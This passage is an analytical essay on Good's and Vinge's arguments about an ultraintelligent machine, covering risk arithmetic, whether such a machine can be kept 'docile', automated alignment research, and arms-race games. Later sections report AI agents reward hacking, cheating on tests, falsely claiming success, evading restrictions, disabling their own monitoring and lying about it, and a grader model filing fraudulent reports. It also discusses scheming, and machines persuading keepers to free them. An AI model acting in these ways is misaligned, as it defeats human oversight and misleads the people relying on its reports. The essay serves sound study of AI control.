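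Dread was already common in Good's day, though. In October 1964 *Fortune* published Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, which begins with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice and says that the computer was making such ancient fears more real. Hope also outlasted the 1960s. Darrach (1970) asked people working on artificial intelligence about a machine that could educate itself to genius level and beyond, and reported that all of them thought it could wipe out war and poverty. Carr also writes that Good did not think the dark outcome likely, which is hard to reconcile with Good being unsure whether the machine's effect would be good or bad.

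### A comparison of risks

Good's premise is easier to test by comparing the risk with the machine to the risk without it. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose that without the machine, humanity has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year. Its chance of surviving 100 years is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Suppose also that the machine would end that risk permanently, but might destroy everyone when it arrives. If the chance of the machine destroying everyone is below 63%, humanity is more likely to survive the century with it than without it.

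| Yearly risk without the machine | Chance of surviving 100 years without it | Highest risk from the machine worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% |
| 1% | 37% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Good's conclusion depends almost entirely on a number he did not give. Someone who believes the 1% figure should accept a machine that is more likely than not to kill everybody, but someone who believes the figure is 0.01% should refuse a machine with a 2% chance of doing so.

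The highest acceptable risk from the machine also depends on how much it reduces the yearly risk from other causes. If it only halves that yearly risk, from 1% to 0.5%, people who survive its arrival have a 61% chance of lasting the century. The highest acceptable risk from the machine then falls from 63% to about 40%.

These figures do not yet justify the word "depends", since they leave a 37% chance of survival. A longer period might justify it. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000, and any constant risk eventually makes extinction almost certain. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years, as treaties and other precautions take effect, humanity has almost an even chance of surviving indefinitely without the machine. To say that survival depends on the machine, Good needed to assume that people could not reduce the danger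 by other means.

The word "early" adds a further claim. Suppose the machine carries a 30% risk if people build it today, but ten years of safety work would cut that to 10%. Building now gives a 70% chance of survival. Waiting means getting through ten dangerous years first:

- at a yearly risk of 1%, the chance is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9, or about 81%, so waiting is better;
- at a yearly risk of 5%, it is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.9, or about 54%, so building now is better.

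The two choices are equally good when the outside risk is about 2.5% a year. The case for haste thus requires a large outside danger or slow progress on safety. Once the machine's own risk is down to 10%, with an outside risk of 1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the machine's risk by at least 0.9 percentage points. Good never discusses whether a later machine might be safer.

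Humanity has survived the 61 years since 1965 without an ultraintelligent machine. The chance of that was about 54% if the yearly risk of extinction was 1%, but only about 4% if it was 5%. A Bayesian like Good would say this favors the lower figure by about twelve to one. The evidence may be weaker than that, because nobody would be alive to do the calculation if humanity had died out. Still, it fits badly with a danger so urgent that people could not wait, and in 1998 Good himself reversed his claim that survival depended on the machine.

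### Vinge's paper without a rescue

Other writers had begun to hedge Good's claim long before that. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, whom lukeprog quotes, wrote that human survival "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but added that the machine may instead take over and make the human race redundant.

Vinge left out Good's claim that human survival depends on building the machine. He begins his quotation from Good with the definition of the machine, which comes after that claim. His 1993 paper describes no war, plague or asteroid from which a superhuman mind would save anyone. The extinction he mentions is one that the Singularity itself might cause.

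Good thought humanity would face ruin without the machine, but Vinge thought life without the Singularity might even be comfortable. If machines never woke up, he wrote, people would probably see the result as a "golden age", although it would also be the end of progress. In another passage, he says that without superhuman minds the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

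Vinge's yearly risk in the comparison above is therefore close to zero, so safety alone would justify accepting almost no risk from the machine. Vinge does offer other benefits, including lives as long as the universe permits, and someone might accept a risk of extinction for those. But people who were already safe would be taking that gamble, so it needs a different defence from Good's.

Nothing in Vinge's paper suggests that he dropped the claim because the Cold War had ended, and his earlier writing counts against that explanation. It is the most obvious one, since the Soviet Union had broken up in December 1991, fifteen months before he spoke in Ohio, and fear of nuclear war had faded. But in his 1983 piece for *Omni*, written during one of the tensest years of the Cold War, he had already predicted minds greater than human ones without presenting them as a rescue. He wrote there that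 a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He treated nuclear war as something that might delay the Singularity, not as a reason to hurry towards it.

Vinge's own premises explain the omission better. If competition will bring about the Singularity anyway, an argument for building the machine matters less. And someone who expects existing models of the future to fail can say that people may be saved or destroyed, but has no grounds for promising that they will be saved. But Vinge never gives either premise as his reason for leaving out Good's sentence. He may have wanted only the paragraph about the explosion.

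Barrat notes that people who quote Good nearly always omit both his opening sentence and his condition that the machine be docile. Vinge's opening sentences, which predict the end of the human era, have been quoted more often. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, for example, placed them at the head of *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012).

### Later forms of the premise

Vinge could easily have come across a newer form of the rescue argument, which Hans Moravec, his fellow speaker in Ohio, had published in 1988. In the passage that lukeprog reproduces, Moravec admits that intelligent machines threaten human existence and asks why anyone should rush towards them. He answers that people have very little choice if their culture is to last. He argues that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the earth or the sun will expand, and that a larger and more capable culture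 will be better at detecting and dealing with such dangers.

Unlike Good, Moravec names his dangers, but most of them are unlikely to end humanity soon. If viruses and asteroids together carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year (another invented number), humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving the next century. Over that period, a machine with even a 1% risk of killing everyone would add more risk than it could remove. "Sooner or later" is a good reason to build the machine eventually, but it leaves centuries to make it safe.

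The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a stronger case for speed in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), because he chose a danger that people might create soon. His example was the use in war or terrorism of advanced nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. If superintelligence comes first, it can protect people from nanotechnology, leaving one serious risk. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive both. If each risk were 20%, for illustration, the chance of survival would be 80% in the first case and 64% in the second. Bostrom concluded that people would probably minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

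His argument assumes that people will develop superintelligence sooner or later, so only the order is in question. It does not assume that humanity is doomed without the machine. It also assumes that haste does not make the machine riskier. If rushing raised the risk from 20% to 40%, the first order would give only a 60% chance of survival, and waiting would be better.

More recent versions promise that superintelligence will solve many problems, many of which do not threaten human survival. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that it would overcome ageing, illness, pollution, hunger and poverty. In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed fixing the climate among its likely achievements. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, said the same year that the world should commit fully to data centres for AI because it was not going to meet its climate goals anyway. *What Good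 is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, cites all three and argues that such promises do not justify taking large risks now.

The part of its case about whether superintelligence is possible or near has dated quickly, because it relies on weaknesses researchers found in AI systems up to 2024. Its argument about what a superintelligence could do for people holds up better. Problems such as climate change persist partly because solving them would require many parties who act in their own short-term interest to behave differently. Any solution must work in time and be morally acceptable to everyone affected, and perhaps no such solution exists. A very intelligent machine might design a cheap way to remove carbon from the air, but it might also produce a fair treaty that no government will sign.

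This objection applies more to Good's premise than to Moravec's. Nuclear war, unlike an asteroid, is a danger because of what governments choose to do, so a machine could end that danger only by persuading governments or by taking the choice away from them. Persuasion might fail, and a machine that takes the choice away is no longer obviously docile.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* adds that trying to build the machine is itself harmful, because AI uses so much energy and water. If a ten-year effort raised the yearly risk of ruin from 1% to 2%, the chance of getting through those ten years would fall from 90% to 82%, before anyone had switched the machine on. The paper even suggests that the attempt could cause human extinction. Few climate scientists expect warming to kill everyone, and data centres cause only a small part of it, so the attempt probably raises the risk of extinction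 from warming by far less than in this example. Climate damage short of extinction can still be a reason to doubt Schmidt's bet.

The futurist David Wood argues on his blog, dw2blog, that passive AI systems which people keep below superintelligence could deliver the hoped-for benefits, including solutions to other threats to human existence. If he is right, survival does not depend on an ultraintelligent machine even when the outside danger is large, since a vaccine designed by a narrower system, for example, protects people just as well. His argument is weaker for dangers from human rivalry, where a better tool may help the attacker as much as the defender.

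Bostrom returned to the timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only people alive now. Nearly all of them will die within a century, even if humanity flourishes, unless ageing can be stopped. He argues that for them, superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. Many of his models favour reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

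About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, close to the hypothetical 1% in the earlier comparison. At that rate, about 7% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Waiting would still improve their overall chances of survival if it cut the risk from the machine from 30% to 10%, but would reduce them if it cut the risk only from 10% to 8%. If we count individual lives in this way, Good's opening sentence is nearly literally true for anyone whom only superintelligence could save from old age. But Good was writing about the survival of man, and ageing has never threatened the species.

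## Whether the machine can be kept under control

Good included a brief proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat complains that people often leave the proviso out. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, ends Good's sentence about the last invention at "ever make", which makes a conditional promise unconditional. Good came close to doing the same. In his conclusions, he forecasts that more likely than not the machine will be built and will be the last invention people need to make. Vinge also quotes this sentence, which omits the proviso. If only a docile machine can be the last invention people need, Good was implying a better than even chance that the machine would be docile, and he gave no reason for it.

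### The wording of the condition

"Docile" originally meant teachable, and now usually means easy to manage. Good may have had both senses in mind, since he expected the machine to learn through reward and punishment, as a child does. But a machine that learns quickly can still be hard to manage, because it may learn what pleases its teachers without coming to want what they want.

Good's condition concerns the machine's disposition because he expected the machine to supply the method of control, which required its cooperation. Turing had thought about control from outside. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning in which Turing imagines people keeping machines "in a subservient position", for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turning off the power works even if the machine is unwilling, as long as it cannot stop anyone from doing so.

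The machine can tell people how to control it only if it knows how, answers honestly and explains the method in a form they can follow. Docility ensures only that it answers honestly. Good's definition seems to imply that it would know how, because working out how to control a machine is an intellectual activity, and the machine far surpasses everyone at those. But it could be better than people at this problem and still not solve it, and there may be no solution. Good's condition also doesn't ensure that people could understand the answer, and if they couldn't, they would have to take it on trust.

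"Us" is vague too. A machine that is docile towards one government or company may be no comfort to anybody else.

The most troublesome word in Good's condition is "keep". People can keep a machine under control only if they already control it, so the condition assumes part of what it is meant to secure. The machine has to be docile before it tells people how to control it, and until then its builders rely on whatever made it docile. Good had at least named the goal in 1959. In a passage that Stafforini reproduces, he wrote that the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how to do so.

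Good's own statistics make the difficulty precise. Let E be the event that the machine gives its owners advice on control that they find convincing. The weight of evidence that E provides for docility is

log [ P(E | docile) / P(E | not docile) ]

If an undocile machine is clever enough to give equally convincing advice, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Owners who thought the machine 70% likely to be docile before it gave the advice should still think it 70% likely afterwards.

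### Starting with a little docility

The condition is not hopelessly circular, though. Engineers once used crude lathes to cut parts for more accurate ones, and each lathe only had to be good enough to help make the next. Similarly, a modestly docile machine might give people a stronger method of control, which they could apply before building anything more capable. Good's word "enough" allows for this, since it implies that docility comes in degrees and need not be perfect.

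Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. If the machine offers a mathematical proof, a simple program can check every line, regardless of who wrote it or why. Even an undocile machine cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, so in this case the ratio is no longer 1 and the advice counts as evidence. But a proof covers only what its definitions capture, and nobody has yet defined "under control" well enough for a proof to show that the machine is under control.

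Suppose each machine helps people control its successor, with some chance of failure at each handover. Whether a small start is enough to keep the machines under control then depends on how that chance changes from one machine to the next.

| Risk of failure at each handover | Chance that 10 handovers all succeed | Chance that 100 all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% every time | 90% | 37% |
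| 5% at first, then half as much each time | 90% | 90% |

If every handover carries the same risk, even a small one, control eventually fails. If each docile machine improves the method enough to halve the risk, the chance of success stays at about 90% however many handovers follow. Good needed the risk to fall in something like this way. It would not if machines became harder to control as they became more capable, unless their advice improved even faster.

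People also need time to act on the advice. In the earlier example where each redesign takes half as long as the one before, the tenth takes about a day and a half. Nobody could get a new method of control, check it and apply it in that time without handing most of the work to the machines.

### Rabbits, robins and chimpanzees

Vinge quotes the proviso in full, then dismisses the idea behind it by pointing out that humans are not the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Part of the comparison is clearly right, because rabbits cannot make people serve them and could not follow an explanation of how to control people even if somebody were willing to give one.

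But the builders of a machine decide how to train it, and they can test it and discard it if they dislike the result. Rabbits did not design people or choose their aims. Vinge's analogy therefore shows what to expect from a superior mind that nobody shaped for service, which is not the kind of machine Good was writing about. Superior intelligence also does not determine who serves whom. Parents are more intelligent than their babies, yet they get up for them at night because evolution has given most parents a strong wish to look after their children, and cleverer parents do not usually have less of that wish.

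Control therefore depends on whether designers can instil the aims they intend, and on this point the human case is less encouraging for Good. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes. It left them with desires that usually had that effect, such as the desire for sex, but many people now satisfy that desire while using contraception. Unlike natural selection, engineers can plan ahead, but they can still reward only the behaviour they detect. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on what may have happened with some of OpenAI's agents. When a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the cheat, which makes cheating more likely next time. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can keep a system's scores rising even though its designers have failed to instil the aim they intended.

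Vinge himself gives a reason to distrust the analogy. Later in his paper, he worries that enhanced humans would carry the "evolutionary baggage" that makes people see competition as deadly, and suggests that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign. If so, how humans treat rabbits is a poor guide to how a machine would treat humans.

Vinge also found docility easy to imagine. He describes a "willing slave" a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. The figures support Good's case, because work that would occupy a person full time would take such a machine a thousandth of its time, so even a faint wish to help could benefit people greatly. Vinge adds "whatever that means" after "safe wish", which is a fair objection, since a machine that grants wishes literally can do a lot of damage without ill will.

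In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots have laws of obedience built into them. Vinge calls this dream of a willing slave "a wonderful one". He objects that people would not build such a machine, rather than that it could not exist.

### Confinement and built-in rules

Vinge directs his two supporting arguments against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine and safely use their results. Vinge describes this proposal as Good's machine "with a dose of caution".

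Vinge argues that physical barriers would eventually fail, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would give them "helpful advice" that also happened to set it free. At that speed, the machine would have more than 2,700 years to think for each day that passed for its keepers. This is a problem for Good, who plans to take the machine's advice on how to control it. Keepers would be safer if they ignored everything the machine told them, but then it would be of no use to them.

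Vinge argues against built-in rules on the grounds that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would therefore favour the more dangerous kind. The loss of ability matters only if someone else would build the unrestricted machine and gain by it, so this argument is no stronger than its premise about competition. Suppose an unrestricted machine could do the work of a million researchers and a safe one the work of half a million. A builder with no rivals could happily accept the difference, because the safe machine would still far outperform human researchers.

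It is also doubtful that safety always reduces ability. Nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions, and much of the work that makes a model obedient also makes it useful. Some rules do reduce ability, however, and Microsoft has proposed to accept that loss. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft, published in September, that is intended to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

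A model that stops at obstacles will finish fewer tasks than one that finds a way past them. Microsoft thus accepts Vinge's point about ability and is betting that it will not lose ground to competitors as a result. That risk is smaller if rivals adopt similar rules, and *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2026) treats the draft as a sign of growing concern across the industry. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the draft does not show that a model would obey it.

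OpenAI has already slowed some of its training. Sam Altman said in an interview quoted on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The company paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. This is weak evidence against Vinge, who would expect competition to rule out such restraint, because a two-week pause is a very short test.

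### Good's condition as a research plan

AI developers now want to ask AI systems how to control AI systems, roughly as Good described. Alignment research is the effort to make these systems act as people intend. Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, automating this research becomes increasingly important if safety work is to keep pace.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute set out a typical version of the plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), drawing on earlier proposals that include two from 2025, by Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer. People first build an agent, Agent 0, and confirm that it is not scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing an aim of its own. Agent 0 then helps them to gather evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people hand over more of the research each time. At every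 stage, the team has to estimate

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

and deploys the new agent only if the estimate is good enough. The hope is that with small enough gaps in capability, each agent can do the research needed to align the next.

This is the defence of Good's condition with the steps filled in. It improves on his wording because no agent has to vouch for itself. But somebody still has to make sure, without an earlier agent's help, that Agent 0 is docile, and Good took that initial docility for granted.

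Experiments on parts of the plan have gone surprisingly well. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem that resembles human control of a superior machine. A weak model trains a stronger one, and the researchers want the stronger model to perform at its best in spite of its teacher's mistakes. The weak model stands for people. Anthropic measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

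PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the student could at best score 80%, a PGR of 0.5 means the student scored 70%.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47). Their second-best method made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

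The agents also cheated. On the mathematics tasks, one of them noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and skipped the teacher. The teacher stood for human beings, so the agent's solution left out human supervision. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the entry. It concluded that any use of automated researchers needs tests they cannot tamper with and people who inspect their methods as well as their results.

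A follow-up from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a more practical job. Each worked on one known fault, such as deception or sycophancy, and tried to train it out of a model without harming the model's general ability. Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The comparison favors the agents, because each human submitted a single idea while the agents could experiment and try again. More surprisingly, starting the agents off with a human idea did not improve their results. Some agents tried to cheat in this study too, for instance by secretly using data from the benchmark.

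*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reached a different conclusion about human help. In its experiments on creating new benchmarks, people still played a pivotal role, above all in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with the August study, where agents had to raise a score on an existing benchmark, because creating a benchmark also requires deciding what is worth measuring. *Aligning Autoresearch* also introduced HackBench, a test on which current research agents were poor at locating hacks.

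Bowkis and colleagues think this difference could make the whole plan fail, even if no agent schemes. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. People make systematic errors when judging some fuzzy tasks, and an agent trained to satisfy human judges will learn to make the mistakes they miss. Deciding whether a powerful agent is safe is a task of this kind. Researchers can't just release the agent to see whether it does serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from these.

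They then have to combine the evidence, which is harder than it looks. Suppose ten studies all indicate that an agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If there is also a 5% chance that the studies share a mistaken assumption that would invalidate them all, that chance rises to at least one in twenty. Agents that share weights, training methods and data are likely to share mistakes, and they can produce far more studies than people could check. In most sciences, later work would expose the error, but here people may deploy a dangerous agent before that happens.

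On this argument, docility is not enough even for the modest purpose Good gave it, because a perfectly docile machine may tell people in good faith how to control it and be wrong. The machine might also claim to have succeeded when it had not. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and in a similar test GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. If there is no way to control an ultraintelligent machine, then finding one is also an impossible task, and people would badly need the machine to tell them so.

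These objections concern future systems, and so far humans have caught many of the errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues also do not say that the plan must fail. They want methods for training agents on fuzzy tasks, by teaching them on easier problems and predicting how the skill carries over, or by breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check.

### OpenAI's published incidents

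Outside such experiments, existing agents are fairly docile most of the time. But by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents ignored instructions or did things their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI often discovered them only months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In some, an agent got around restrictions or used resources that nobody had given it. In one, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were "ethical", then carried on. An earlier batch included an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient", as Forlini puts it.

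The nineteen cases don't establish how often such behavior occurs, and none of them shows a machine that people could not stop. They do show that "docile" can mean both willing to do a task and willing to accept limits. Many of these agents tried too hard to finish the job they had been given and failed to respect limits. Good's condition requires both kinds of docility, because a machine eager to please might still treat its own controls as an obstacle to the work.

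It also needs honesty, which some of the agents lacked. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two October cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behaviour, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. In another case, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. A plan in which each machine helps people to assess the next one depends on reports of that kind. People can still find such lies by checking the records, but this would be much harder with a machine that far surpassed them.

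### From disobedience to extinction

Even if Vinge is right that the machine would serve nobody, it would cause human extinction only if its aims conflicted with human survival and it had the power to act on them despite resistance. He calls physical extinction only "one possibility", and his own examples are mixed. Humans are not the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees, yet all three still exist. People hunt and farm rabbits but also keep them as pets, and they mostly leave robins alone. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people want their forests for other purposes.

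Even a docile machine would not necessarily save humanity. Vinge repeats Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments with such power might decide they no longer needed citizens. An obedient ultraintelligent machine could put a government in the same position.

Still, whether Good's gamble is worth taking depends heavily on the chance that the machine is docile. In the earlier comparison, with an outside risk of 1% a year, humanity had a 37% chance of surviving a century without the machine. Suppose that a docile machine would remove every danger, and that one that wasn't docile would kill everyone half the time and otherwise leave the existing risks unchanged. Building the machine then improves the odds of survival if the chance of docility is above about 22%. If the outside risk is 0.1% a year, the chance has to be above 83%. With no outside danger, as in Vinge's paper, it would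 have to be 100%.

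## Competition and whether the machine can be prevented

Vinge thought people could not choose to leave the machine unbuilt, even if nobody could be sure of controlling it. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and that progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. His reason was competition. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only makes sure that someone else gets it first. Because the advantage is not only military, a treaty that bound every army would still leave banks and film studios with a reason to buy the next system.

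Good's 1965 paper does not argue that competition makes the machine impossible to prevent. He wanted the machine built early and wondered who would pay for it, so he had no reason to ask how anyone might prevent it. He did not appeal to international competition until 1998.

### The "if" in Vinge's premise

Vinge's claim is conditional, and he took the condition seriously. The condition might fail if, for example, Searle or Penrose were right. Searle argued that a computer program only manipulates symbols and so never understands anything, however well it performs. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see truths that no algorithm can reach.

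Vinge mentions Penrose's and Searle's arguments together, but they have different consequences for his own. If Penrose is right, machines lack an ability that people have and may never out-design their designers. If Searle is right but Penrose is not, a machine would fail only Vinge's requirement that it be "awake". It could still design a better chip or win a war without understanding anything, and countries would compete for it just as hard.

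Another doubt concerned hardware. Participants in the 1992 workshop guessed that the largest computers fell short of the brain by a factor of anywhere from a thousand or less to ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap closes in 15 years and a ten-billionfold gap in 50. Even the larger gap would therefore only delay the Singularity, unless progress stopped first. Vinge's case that the Singularity might never happen thus depends mostly on people failing to automate chip design.

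Twelve years later, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he was more cautious, calling the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic future. He suggested, half in jest, that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Software would then double in effectiveness when hardware went from a thousand units of power to a million, but hardware would have to reach a trillion units for software to double again. In that case, big software projects would keep failing, and programs would never be good enough to support radical hardware research. A catastrophe might also come first, because humans are their own worst enemies and all live in one small place.

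His full position can be written as a product:

P(Singularity) = P(possible) × P(no catastrophe first) × P(nobody prevents it)

The competition premise sets only the last term to 1. Someone can agree with everything Vinge wrote about competition, give the other two terms values of 80% and 90%, and so put the probability of the Singularity at 72%.

### Cade's version

The argument from rivalry predates 1993. lukeprog quotes a 1966 passage by a writer named Cade, published a year after Good's paper. Cade expected political leaders to realise slowly that machines of superhuman intelligence were possible, and that building one would take a major national effort. A nation that had spent so much would want to use its machine for its biggest policy decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make those decisions worse, but leaving it unrestricted would in effect hand the machine control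 of the country.

Cade thought some nation would do so anyway, because a nation led by a superior and unemotional intelligence would soon dominate the world. The others would then have to choose between "mechanical ministers" of their own and rule by foreigners who already had them. He expected the process to end in a single dictatorship over the whole earth. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the computers takes over.

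In Cade's account, the winning nation seems to gain little. It dominates the others only by handing control of itself to the machine, which then rules its citizens along with everyone else.

### A game for two states

A simple game illustrates the difficulty. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build the machine or hold back. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
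|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. Building is better by one point in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both build and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It fits what Vinge says about bans, because if A alone outlaws the machine, B's payoff for building rises from 1 to 4.

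The value of 4 for building alone is based on the assumption that the state can use the machine it builds. Vinge denies this because he thinks the machine would not be anyone's tool. So suppose that building alone is worth only 2.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now a state that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 by holding back too and 2 by building. Neither state gains by breaking an agreement to hold back, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual building is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to build gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from building. A should hold back if p is above one half.

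This is a tension in Vinge's paper, because the stronger his case that nobody can control the machine, the weaker the reason to be the first to build it. Grace (2023) makes the same point in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI may win this one. The second table arguably still favours the builder too much, because it leaves the state that held back worse off than the one that built. A machine that serves nobody has no reason to favour the country that made it. If the outcome is equally bad for both, no state ever gains by building.

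In practice, leaders would be unsure whether they could control the machine. Katja Grace's earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), represents that doubt as a probability in a game. Each player has ten units, building uses one, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. If anyone builds, there is also a chance, which Grace sets at 50%, that everybody loses everything. At those odds, each player should do whatever the other does.

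More generally, if the chance of destruction is q, her payoffs give a player who builds alone an expected 9 − 20q, compared with 0 if nobody builds. If the other player is building, joining in is worth −1 − 10q and holding back is worth −10.

| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other does |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the other does |
| Above 90% | Hold back, whatever the other does |

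Grace warns that the numbers are made up, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the price of the research. Raising that loss from 10 units to 100 lowers the first boundary from 45% to about 8%, so mutual restraint becomes stable at a much smaller risk. But the second boundary stays at 90%. If its rival is going to build anyway, a state faces the danger of extinction whether or not it joins in, so it may as well try to win. On this model, Vinge was right that governments in deadly fear might keep going, but only if each expected the others to.

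### Why a state might build it anyway

Vinge's best defence is probably that he wrote about the advantage of "every advance in automation", not only the last one. A country gains from a better translation program or missile guidance system long before anyone builds a machine that nobody can control. Vinge also expected the event to surprise even the researchers who caused it, so a country would not know which step was the last safe one.

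Suppose each step benefits the state that takes it by 1, harms its rival by 1, and has a 1% chance of producing an uncontrollable machine that harms each state by 50. The expected harm from the machine is 0.5 to each state, so the state that takes the step gains 0.5 overall, although the two together lose 1. After 69 steps, there is about a 50% chance that one of the steps has produced the machine, without either state choosing to build it.

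A state may also be wrong about its ability to control what it builds. Leaders act on the payoffs they expect, so a government that believes it has solved the control problem will follow the first table even if the second is correct. Such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of builders grows. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking their machine is safe, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 65%.

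Distrust alone can lead a state to build the machine, even if the state has made no mistake about it. In the second game, a state that thinks its rival is 40% likely to hold back should build, even though it would prefer that nobody did. Secrecy makes this worse. In his 2005 talk, Vinge assumed that nobody could ban secret military research on intelligence amplification, so he recommended encouraging public research instead.

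Grace reports a further argument, from conversations with her friends, that racing is worthwhile if the other side has worse values and there is even a small chance of surviving an uncontrolled machine. She replies that people anywhere with vast intelligence at their disposal might create a similarly good world, and that a state can also improve its own prospects by making its rival's machine safer.

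One of Grace's models illustrates the second reply. A rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of whatever the player learns about safety also protects the rival's machine. An unsafe machine has a 7% chance of causing doom. Grace found that the player's best choice was to put everything into safety, even though this gave up any chance of finishing first, because the player was better off if the rival won with some safety than if the player won with none. She doubts that her models are very good, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that safety research spreads, but it shows that having a reckless rival isn't necessarily a reason to race.

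### Technologies that people have held back

People have passed up many advantages that technology offered them. Grace lists nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning among the technologies that she guesses are valuable but that people have drastically slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. In the 1970s, researchers working on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own experiments, then agreed on rules that prohibited some of them.

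Competition can also be weak even when nobody is trying to hold a technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

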